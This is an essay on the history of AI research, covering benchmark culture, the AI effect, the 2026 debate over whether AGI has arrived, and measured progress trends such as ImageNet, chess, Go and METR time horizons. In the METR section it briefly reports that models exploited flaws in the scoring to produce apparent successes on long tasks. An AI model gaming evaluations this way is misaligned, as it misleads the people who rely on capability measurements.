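The date fits a change in how researchers judged one another's work. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI, including DARPA programme managers. In 1985 one of those managers, Allen Sears, proposed that the agency hold competitions in speech recognition and fund the team that transcribed the most words correctly from recordings it had not heard before. The first competition, in 1987, set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon against a statistical model from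 the company BBN. The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), such a benchmark has a task, a score, a public ranking, and a fixed dataset with separate training and evaluation portions. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates the idea to the late 1950s, with a long period of disuse in the 1970s. In the 1980s, money began to depend on benchmark results.

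People who lived through the change remember it as a break. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language-technology researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. The oldest recalled a small community where everyone knew each other. DARPA asked for no deliverables, and a demonstration succeeded if it made colleagues gasp. Some regret the loss of funding for strange ideas. Others said that the field could finally use scores to rule out elegant methods that did not work.

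So the new standard of success was in place about 25 years before AlexNet won by it. It is less clear whether that standard replaced an older paradigm. Koch and Peterson describe symbolic AI as a "protoscience" of tribes around Minsky, McCarthy, and Newell and Simon, who could not agree on what a good theory would look like. Most of the researchers at Dartmouth did think that machines should work by manipulating symbols, but the tribes had no agreed way to tell who was right.

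### Whether there was a crisis

The statistical turn did follow something like a crisis. Koch and Peterson report that by 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, a leading language researcher, were warning the public about the limits of expert systems. That year McCarthy pleaded for more rigorous evaluation in a presidential address.

It is harder to find a crisis before deep learning. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) looked for signs of one in preprint abstracts. They had a language model record whether each paper assumed the established method, disputed it or reported its limitations, and tracked the share of each answer by quarter. They counted a share as unusual if it stayed, for two quarters in a row, more than two standard deviations above its average in an initial baseline period.

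In computer vision, the established method was to describe images with hand-designed features. Disputes about it crossed the threshold at the start of 2013, one quarter after AlexNet, and reports of its limitations crossed it only in 2014. In language processing, the established method was the recurrent network, the family that includes the LSTM. Neither disputes nor reported limitations crossed the threshold there, even as the transformer took over. The share of papers that assumed recurrence did cross it, in early 2016, and Ustyuzhanin and colleagues count this as five quarters' warning of the transformer. But that crossing marked a peak in the popularity of recurrent networks, which is close to the opposite of a crisis.

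The result for vision is weaker than it looks. The vision data begin in 2010 and the rule needs a three-year baseline, so it could not have detected a dispute before early 2013. Abstracts are also poor evidence of private doubts. Still, the interviews support the same conclusion. The vision researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues said AlexNet's result floored leading figures in the field. They would have been less surprised if the field had already been in crisis.

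### A dispute about proof

Before 2012, supporters of neural networks and supporters of support-vector machines disagreed about what made a method good. Their argument was about convexity. The height of a landscape can represent a model's error, with each position representing one setting of the model's parameters. A convex landscape is a single bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill must reach the lowest point. Support-vector machines have convex landscapes. The landscape of a neural network has many hollows, and training may end in one that is not the deepest.

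The pioneers whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remember having papers rejected on these grounds for years. When the main neural-network conference turned their work down in 2007, they took participants to a rival meeting at a Vancouver hotel. In a talk there titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that if networks worked without a guarantee, the theory was at fault. Up to this point, the history closely matches what Kuhn would expect, with each side winning by its own standard.

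However, both sides also cared about errors on new data, and that gave them a common test. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". It took striking results on a benchmark that the community broadly understood, Wilson says, to start changing minds. Sceptics who change their minds over a shared test are hard to square with any strong form of incommensurability.

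There is better evidence for a weaker form, in which words change their meaning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) examines how the term "language model" has stayed in use while what it refers to has changed. A study that counts vocabulary, as Hall and colleagues' did, could miss such a shift. Yet researchers can still apply the same loss to old and new models, so the change of meaning has not stopped them from comparing the two.

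### New exemplars and the fate of the old methods

AlexNet easily qualifies as a new exemplar. One participant told Gururaja and colleagues that in the years afterwards, it felt as if every other vision paper took a network trained on ImageNet and tuned it for a new dataset. Several described the same pattern in language processing, where each big result is followed by a wave of papers that apply the new method to everything. When the easy gains run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws or look for something different. Participants often called these episodes "paradigm shifts", but they happen every few years, so most are probably closer to Kuhn's normal science, in which researchers extend a successful model, than to revolutions. Some participants thought the turn to large pre-trained models had changed the field more than earlier cycles had, though they were speaking just as ChatGPT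 appeared.

The older methods lost ground. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for five families of methods from 90,000 papers in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. The rate for deep learning began to rise rapidly in 2013, while the other four stayed level and so made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found a sharper fall in computer vision, where hand-designed features fell from 45 percent of the sampled papers in 2010 to 1 percent in 2019. The older methods declined more in research than in use, since data scientists still routinely use decision trees and related methods.

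The change among individual researchers was less dramatic. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference. The researchers who had published the most changed direction the least.

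The penalty for persistence is small, and it was near zero until 2015, so the rewards seem to have shifted gradually. In a comparison of 926 matched pairs, it was about one percentile point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study also counts a neural-network specialist who carried on as persistent, just like someone who stuck with support-vector machines. It therefore measures whether researchers stuck to their own past work, which is not quite the same as sticking to the old paradigm.

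### Deep learning as a research programme

Lakatos's account fits the long survival of neural networks better. The research programme's hard core was roughly that a network can learn what it needs from examples, without anyone writing the rules. Researchers could revise the number of layers, the training procedure and the shape of the units. The programme kept that core through two long slumps.

In 2007 Bengio and LeCun also predicted that networks with many layers would overtake shallow methods, such as support-vector machines, as datasets grew larger and more varied. At the time, shallow methods did very well on small datasets. Deep networks later overtook them on ImageNet, which had 1.2 million training pictures. By Lakatos's criteria, this successful prediction is the strongest point in deep learning's favour.

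In Lakatos's terms, symbolic AI in the 1980s looks like a degenerating programme. When expert systems proved brittle, their builders added more rules, then probabilities for the rules, then elaborate networks of concepts. Cardon and colleagues write that everyone in the field admired the most ambitious of these systems, a store of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, but no one used it. However, the methods that AlexNet beat in 2012 were statistical, and they were not obviously in decline. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning won because it could exploit large datasets and faster chips, and that no major intellectual advance was involved. If they are even half right, Lakatos's and Kuhn's theories both leave out much of the cause, because they explain change mainly by what scientists think and find rather than by developments such as the falling price of graphics cards.

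Lakatos also set no limit on how long scientists could stay with a struggling programme, as his friend Paul Feyerabend complained. A funder who applied Lakatos's theory in 2000 might well have given up on neural networks.

### Whether engineering has paradigms

Theories of scientific change may not apply to AI at all, because AI is engineering. Kuhn and Lakatos wrote about theories of nature, while an engineer can pick whichever tool works without discarding the old one. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the field as having largely followed Feyerabend's principle of "anything goes", with benchmarks as the only restraint, which would mean there was never a paradigm to overthrow.

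One reply is that Kuhn's deepest sense of "paradigm" was the exemplar, a concrete solution that students learn to extend, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out. Engineers learn this way at least as much as physicists do. Both camps in AI also made claims about minds that could be false. Hinton has said that a thought is a large pattern of neural activity and nothing like a string of symbols, and that the symbolic school "just made a huge mistake".

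Benchmarks also favour some methods over others. Machine-learning papers in the 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learn from little data. Koch and Peterson found that tables of accuracy alone, which favour whoever can train the largest model, have largely replaced those plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks in turn increased the reliance on benchmarks, because the networks are so opaque that reviewers had little to judge except the score.

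These replies justify talking about exemplars and standards. They do less to support incommensurability, because a field that ranks its methods by one number can compare them more easily than most sciences can. Such comparisons may be getting harder, though. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers now highlight serve mainly to position their models in the market. Outsiders with an unfashionable method may therefore find it harder to be taken seriously than AlexNet's developers did in 2012.

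## The AI effect: how the meaning of "AI" moves

The AI effect is the tendency to raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. If people do this, a history of AI will contain few successes. People usually illustrate the effect with a remark attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler wrote in *CV*, a web page of his adages, that what he actually said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

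The misquotation turns a remark about people into one about the name of a research field. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. The wrong version spread through Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which called it Tesler's Theorem. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, came out the same year. In a passage quoted in Krašovec's *The AI effect today* (2025), McCorduck recalls that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

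These remarks make three different claims. McCorduck's is that once a machine can do a task, people stop counting that task as a sign of intelligence. In the misquotation, techniques lose the name "AI" once they work reliably. Tesler's own version is that people redefine human nature so that machines fall outside it. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, software firms renamed their expert systems "business logic" to escape a bad reputation, which did not require anyone to change their mind about what thinking is.

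### What the experiments measured

The claim about human nature has the most direct experimental support. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford, tested it in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as logic, language and face recognition, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. They checked the list with 200 people, who rated humans as slightly more capable than AI on the shared attributes and much more capable on the distinctive ones.

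Then about 800 people read an article, half of them "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half a piece about trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. The effect persisted in further experiments that tested other explanations, including that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one of these experiments, just telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

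Santoro and Monin had also expected people to give less weight to logic, language and the other attributes they share with machines, but this did not happen. Participants only gave more weight to attributes that machines lack, which is half of what Tesler described. The researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology and Simmons's article both give the direction of the shift but not its size. Participants gave their ratings straight after the reading, so the ratings can't show that such a shift lasts for years, as the historical claim requires. The study also took place before ChatGPT was widely known, when a machine with a sense of humour was harder to imagine.

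In three experiments from 2025 with 920 people, participants who saw robots as more autonomous did rate agency as less essential to being human, which is the downgrading that Santoro and Monin had looked for. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found that after seeing a language model's responses, people rated their own ability to act and to feel more highly, but were less inclined to call those abilities uniquely human. So they conceded some of these abilities to the machine instead of redefining what separates humans from machines. The results are compatible, since a person can think that feeling is essential to being human without thinking that only humans feel. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that humanlike machines can make people seem less human, but that the comparison favours people when the machine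 has abilities no human could have.

The closest test of McCorduck's claim about tasks comes from art. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI, because they found it less creative. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Since the artwork was identical, its quality cannot explain the difference. The difference may not be pure prejudice, though, because some people use "creative" to describe how a work was made as well as how it looks.

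Krašovec, a researcher at the University of Ljubljana, proposes that the AI effect arises because people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and cannot easily separate the two. When a machine behaves intelligently, they feel pressure to regard it as self-aware. They are sure it isn't, so they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. Krašovec adds that such denials were fairly rare while machines performed poorly, which is hard to reconcile with McCorduck's account of critics who were already complaining about checkers programs. Krašovec also accuses others of denying the intelligence of current programs, but does the same to the previous generation by declaring that early symbolic AI "was unintelligent" because it applied preset rules.

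### How techniques lose the name and get it back

The evidence about techniques is mostly individual cases. Communications of the ACM gives several, but does not count how many methods kept the name "AI" and how many lost it. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy transcription software for home computers that descended from IBM's statistical speech research, and probably few buyers thought of it as AI. Hand-written rules became central to network security.

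In a keyword search, the citation study by Cardon and colleagues found nearly four times as many publications on neural networks and related methods as publications that mention "artificial intelligence" at all. If both searches covered the same parts of each record, at least 74 percent of the neural-network publications by early 2018 did not use the phrase. The true share must be higher, because many of the papers that did use it were about something else. These rough counts do not show whether that share was growing.

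Similar mathematics is sometimes called AI in one setting and not in another. De Programmatica Ipsum, a magazine about programming, remarks that writing a function as a sum of other functions is "boring old computer science" when the other functions are waves, as in a Fourier transform, but AI when they are the units of a neural network. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the transform uses a fixed set of waves while a network adjusts its units to fit the data. But statisticians also adjust parameters when they fit a curve to data, and they seldom call that AI.

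In the 2010s the term "AI" expanded again, as companies began applying it to neural networks they had been selling as machine learning, deep learning or big data. IBM had kept the label off Jelinek's speech research, but used it early for Watson, the program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson worked by finding phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the clue. Watson and the speech research had much in common, and the biggest change was in the value of the label.

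People were stretching the word before then. In Hofstadter's 1981 dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, one character is baffled by advertisements for "intelligent ovens", and another points out that people hear just as often that computers are really dumb. Advertisers were stretching the word while critics were narrowing it, so the meaning did not simply swing from one usage to the other.

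Users can also be too ready to see a mind in a simple program. McCorduck (2019) describes in *This Could Be Important* how the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov, visiting Stanford in 1965, tried a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He knew it was a machine, but he began to confide his worries about his wife and children. Krašovec calls this tendency the ELIZA effect, after the program of that name, and places it at the opposite end of the same scale as the AI effect. In both cases people measure the machine against their intuitive idea of a human mind.

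### How each movement distorts a history

Suppose researchers in 1980 set themselves ten problems and solve four by 2000, and people stop calling the resulting products AI. A historian who then lists the "problems of AI" finds only the six unsolved ones and reports a success rate of zero, when the true rate is 40 percent. If this happens every decade, the field seems to have failed continuously until the present, because only its recent successes are still called AI. The latest systems then look like a sharper break with the past than they are.

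Relabelling produces a different error. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers on neural networks every year, and the share that use the phrase "artificial intelligence" rises from 10 to 60 percent. Anyone who counts the phrase would conclude that AI research had grown sixfold, even though the amount of research hadn't changed. Research on neural networks did grow enormously after 2012, so relabelling could at most have exaggerated the boom, but a count of the phrase alone can't show how much of the increase came from new research and how much from relabelling.

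Relabelling also changes how people understand older work. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has said that "artificial intelligence" was a poor choice of words in the 1950s and that "applied statistics" would have been right. Haigh replies in Communications of the ACM that this describes most current systems well but gets the past wrong, because the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. Chiang read the term's present meaning back into a period when it meant something else. Readers who do the same will either overlook symbolic AI or mistake it for a primitive form of machine learning, and either way the history will look more continuous than it was.

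### When moving the goalposts is a correction

Critics who raise the standard after a machine meets it may have learned from the machine's success that the old test was a bad one. Chess is the usual example. Strong human players concentrate, plan and study for years, so it seemed reasonable to expect that a machine would need general intelligence to win. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and would do other things besides play chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. It was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence.

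*Human Learning about AI* (2024) helps explain why such tests appeal to people. The study used mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard humans find them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and many kept doing so after seeing plenty of results. If people assume that what is hard for them is also hard for a machine, they will keep choosing tests that turn out to measure less than they hoped.

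Benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to headlines that treat a high score on a test labelled "reading comprehension" as proof of that ability. McCorduck found the quarrel over whether machines "really think" tiresome, but even she cites an acknowledgement in a 2017 survey that champion programs falter when the task changes slightly.

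It would be fair to expect people who change the test for AI after a machine passes it to name something that the old test was supposed to guarantee and that the machine still cannot do. Deep Blue's critics could do this easily, but the critics in McCorduck's account often could not.

Some critics have never changed their standard, which is a problem for Krašovec's view that the denial always comes after the achievement. An essay in The American Scholar bases its argument on Ada Lovelace's 1843 statement that a computer "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The essay emphasizes "whatever" and argues that computers will keep producing feats that look like thought, because people keep working out how to order them, but that none of these feats will be thinking. This position is consistent, but it fits expert systems better than neural networks, because engineers trained today's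 models to translate French better than anyone knew how to order a machine to do it.

### The 2026 dispute over general intelligence

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a *Nature* comment that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. They used a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. They also argued that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines the same way. They ranked that behaviour in three tiers: adequate conversation, expert performance such as Olympiad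 gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had met the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

On this view, critics have demanded more of machines than of people. Chen and colleagues partly blame companies, which set standards based on what would be profitable, such as perfect reliability.

In their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that enthusiasts are the ones who have moved the goalposts, by lowering the standard for AGI. The term used to mean robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and now some people use it for high scores on benchmarks. Their best evidence is an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models answered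 confidently. This meets the rule for a fair correction, because they name an ability that the matching scores had concealed.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Its figures on how few workplace tasks AI can do come from studies published in 2023. It also plays down the mathematical problems that AI had solved by early 2026, arguing that some had stayed open because they were obscure. AI has since proved theorems that are clearly not obscure.

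The claim that AGI had an original standard is only partly right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which scores an agent $\pi$ as follows:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in one of them, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. The definition rewards breadth, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure can find $K$. Legg and Hutter also set no threshold, so anyone who says that AGI has or has not arrived must add one.

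The philosophers who responded in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* mostly criticised Chen and colleagues' reasoning. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. By their definition, a disembodied alien that could only talk might be intelligent without having general intelligence, because it could not control movement.

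Tim Maudlin rejected the appeal to behaviour altogether. A large enough table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so he argued that how a system produces its answers is evidence and that considering it isn't prejudice. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considered its size irrelevant and added that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. A model that fits in a data centre cannot have stored every conversation, so it must have found regularities that make the table unnecessary, and finding regularities is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

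Maudlin also says that no output alone would persuade him. His standard will therefore never move, but no benchmark result can count against it either. Anyone who disagrees with him has to argue about how the models work inside.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, argues that the bigger problem is the question itself. It also objects that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence", an ordinary description, to "AGI", a term with its own history. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), another blog post, holds that the meaning of "intelligent" depends on how people use the word and that nobody can settle it by decree. If so, the argument may end once speakers get used to calling machines intelligent, or to withholding the word. McCorduck thought this had already happened. Long before ChatGPT, she wrote that the question of whether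 machines can think had lasted through the eighties "until the answer was, Of course". In 2026 four professors were still arguing for much the same answer, over five pages in *Nature*.

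## Performance and compute records: steady trends or jumps

Performance records avoid much of the quarrel over words, because a chess rating or an error rate doesn't depend on what people call the program. But the same record can look like a jump in one graph and like steady progress in another, so a claim that AI advanced suddenly means little unless "suddenly" is defined.

### Counting a jump in years

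AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study of other technologies for what they suggest about AI, offers a workable definition. The research group extends the earlier trend and counts how many years early the new result arrived. Suppose a record stood at $y_0$ in year $t_0$, had been growing by $r$ a year, and reached $y_1$ in year $t_1$. The size of the jump $J$ is

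$$J = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

In the group's example, a record that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the result came 95 years early. If the earlier growth was exponential, the formula applies to the logarithm of the record instead. With earlier growth of a third of a percent a year, the result would be about 81 years early.

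AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, book production and the energy of particle accelerators. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen contained one equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these jumps are weak evidence because the records are sparse or noisy. Only ten events put a record more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend, among them the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Jumps are less common than these figures suggest, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain them.

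The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve one uses to extend the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Whether progress looks steady or sudden depends just as much on the choice of measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a study led by Katja Grace, points out that the 1858 telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have crossed the Atlantic faster by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not compete for the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly that far, and by then they were much faster than ships. Progress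 in AI can look sudden for a similar reason when a program improves for years before it is good enough to start passing a test.

Two of the 38 trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI. Neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress, though Grace acknowledges that two trends is a small sample.

### Chess, Go and ImageNet

Chess has the best record, because programs have played one another for decades and earned Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 75%. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association for 1984 to 2018 and finds that they rose in nearly a straight line. The largest departure, in 2008, put ratings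 four years ahead of the trend.

Even that jump was partly an artefact, because the association had moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. *Rating Lists*, a separate list on the hobby site rebel13.nl, shows the best single-processor program gaining 87 points that year, compared with an average of 39 a year between 2006 and 2021. By that measure, the jump amounted to a little over one extra year of average progress, and the top rating did not change in 2009.

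Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year when the best program's rating on the Swedish list passed the best human rating. (Ratings that programs earn against one another are not strictly comparable with human ones.) Deep Blue ran on hardware that IBM had built for the purpose, while the Swedish list tests programs on ordinary computers. A trend line for the best computer chess on any hardware, whatever the price, would probably have been less smooth than the Swedish list's.

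DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil at the board game Go, a result some specialists had thought was a decade away. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) argues that the advance was less sudden than it seemed. The smallest version DeepMind tested used 48 CPUs and one GPU, and was at best slightly stronger than existing programs. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The extra hardware alone raised the program's rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 99 percent of games.

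Brundage also recalls that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. His accuracy is less impressive because progress then slowed, and a forecaster who extended the trend again in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Rival programs had also begun to use neural networks in the months before AlphaGo's victory, and one of them gained two or three amateur ranks. AlphaGo was well ahead of the existing trend, but that trend came from small teams with modest computers, and nobody had one for large teams with enormous computers.

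Over a longer period, progress in Go looks gradual and then very fast. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to improve from human beginner to the level of the world's best player, which they reached in 2017. That October, a new AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player in May. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, which took chess programs roughly nine years.

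ImageNet is the case that matters most for the history of deep learning, and its earlier record is the shortest. The contest began in 2010, when the winner got 28.2 percent of the images wrong. The figure for 2011 was 25.8 percent. AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong in 2012, or about 15 percent in a version that had trained on extra images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in three ways:

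| Measure | Change, 2010–11 | Change, 2011–12 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Natural logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 |

The last two are better measures, since going from 50 percent wrong to 49 is surely easier than going from 2 percent to 1. None of the measures puts AlexNet close to ten years ahead of the trend. But the trend is a line through only two points, and a small change in either would change the result. If the 2011 winner had got 27.3 percent wrong, AlexNet would have been about 11 years early even on the raw error rate.

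The ImageNet error rate kept falling quickly after AlexNet, reaching 4.5 percent in 2015 according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. It fell by about 9 percent in 2011, by 36 percent in 2012, and then by an average of 35 percent a year for three years, before progress slowed. AlexNet therefore looks more like the first year of a much faster trend than a one-off jump. Sharp changes in the rate of progress are common in other technologies too. Grace found them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

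### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Chess ratings say nothing about language models, and most tests of language models become too easy within a year or two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes an average of their successful times. A model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

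$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. It also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original task set. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half to three hours, and failed every time on another third.

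Time horizons have risen in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228, puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These doubling times correspond to growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year, which suggests that progress sped up. But part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

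The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. This could exaggerate the growth of 2023 and 2024, which started from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, but it cannot explain the growth that followed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, from a year later, at about 12 hours. The horizon doubled roughly every 100 days in that period, even though progress should be harder at these lengths.

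METR's measurements also have weaknesses for long tasks. Its set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the other 26. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a correction to the statistical model that lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent and older ones by less. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

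The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in each variation. This is because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

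METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The exponential trend is clearest for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

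### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route to a long record, and Epoch AI uses their method for its Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so four-fifths of the possible pairs were missing. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both tests, much as an exam board can compare two years' papers through pupils who sat both. The method assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

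$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Many sets of values would fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes nothing, and neither does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

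On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They would score 18 and 84 percent on a benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 3. Epoch AI uses a different scale for its published index, so its scores cannot be compared directly with these.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To see whether the pace had changed, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines and estimated from the data where they met. The break fell in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. The later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of two they had set.

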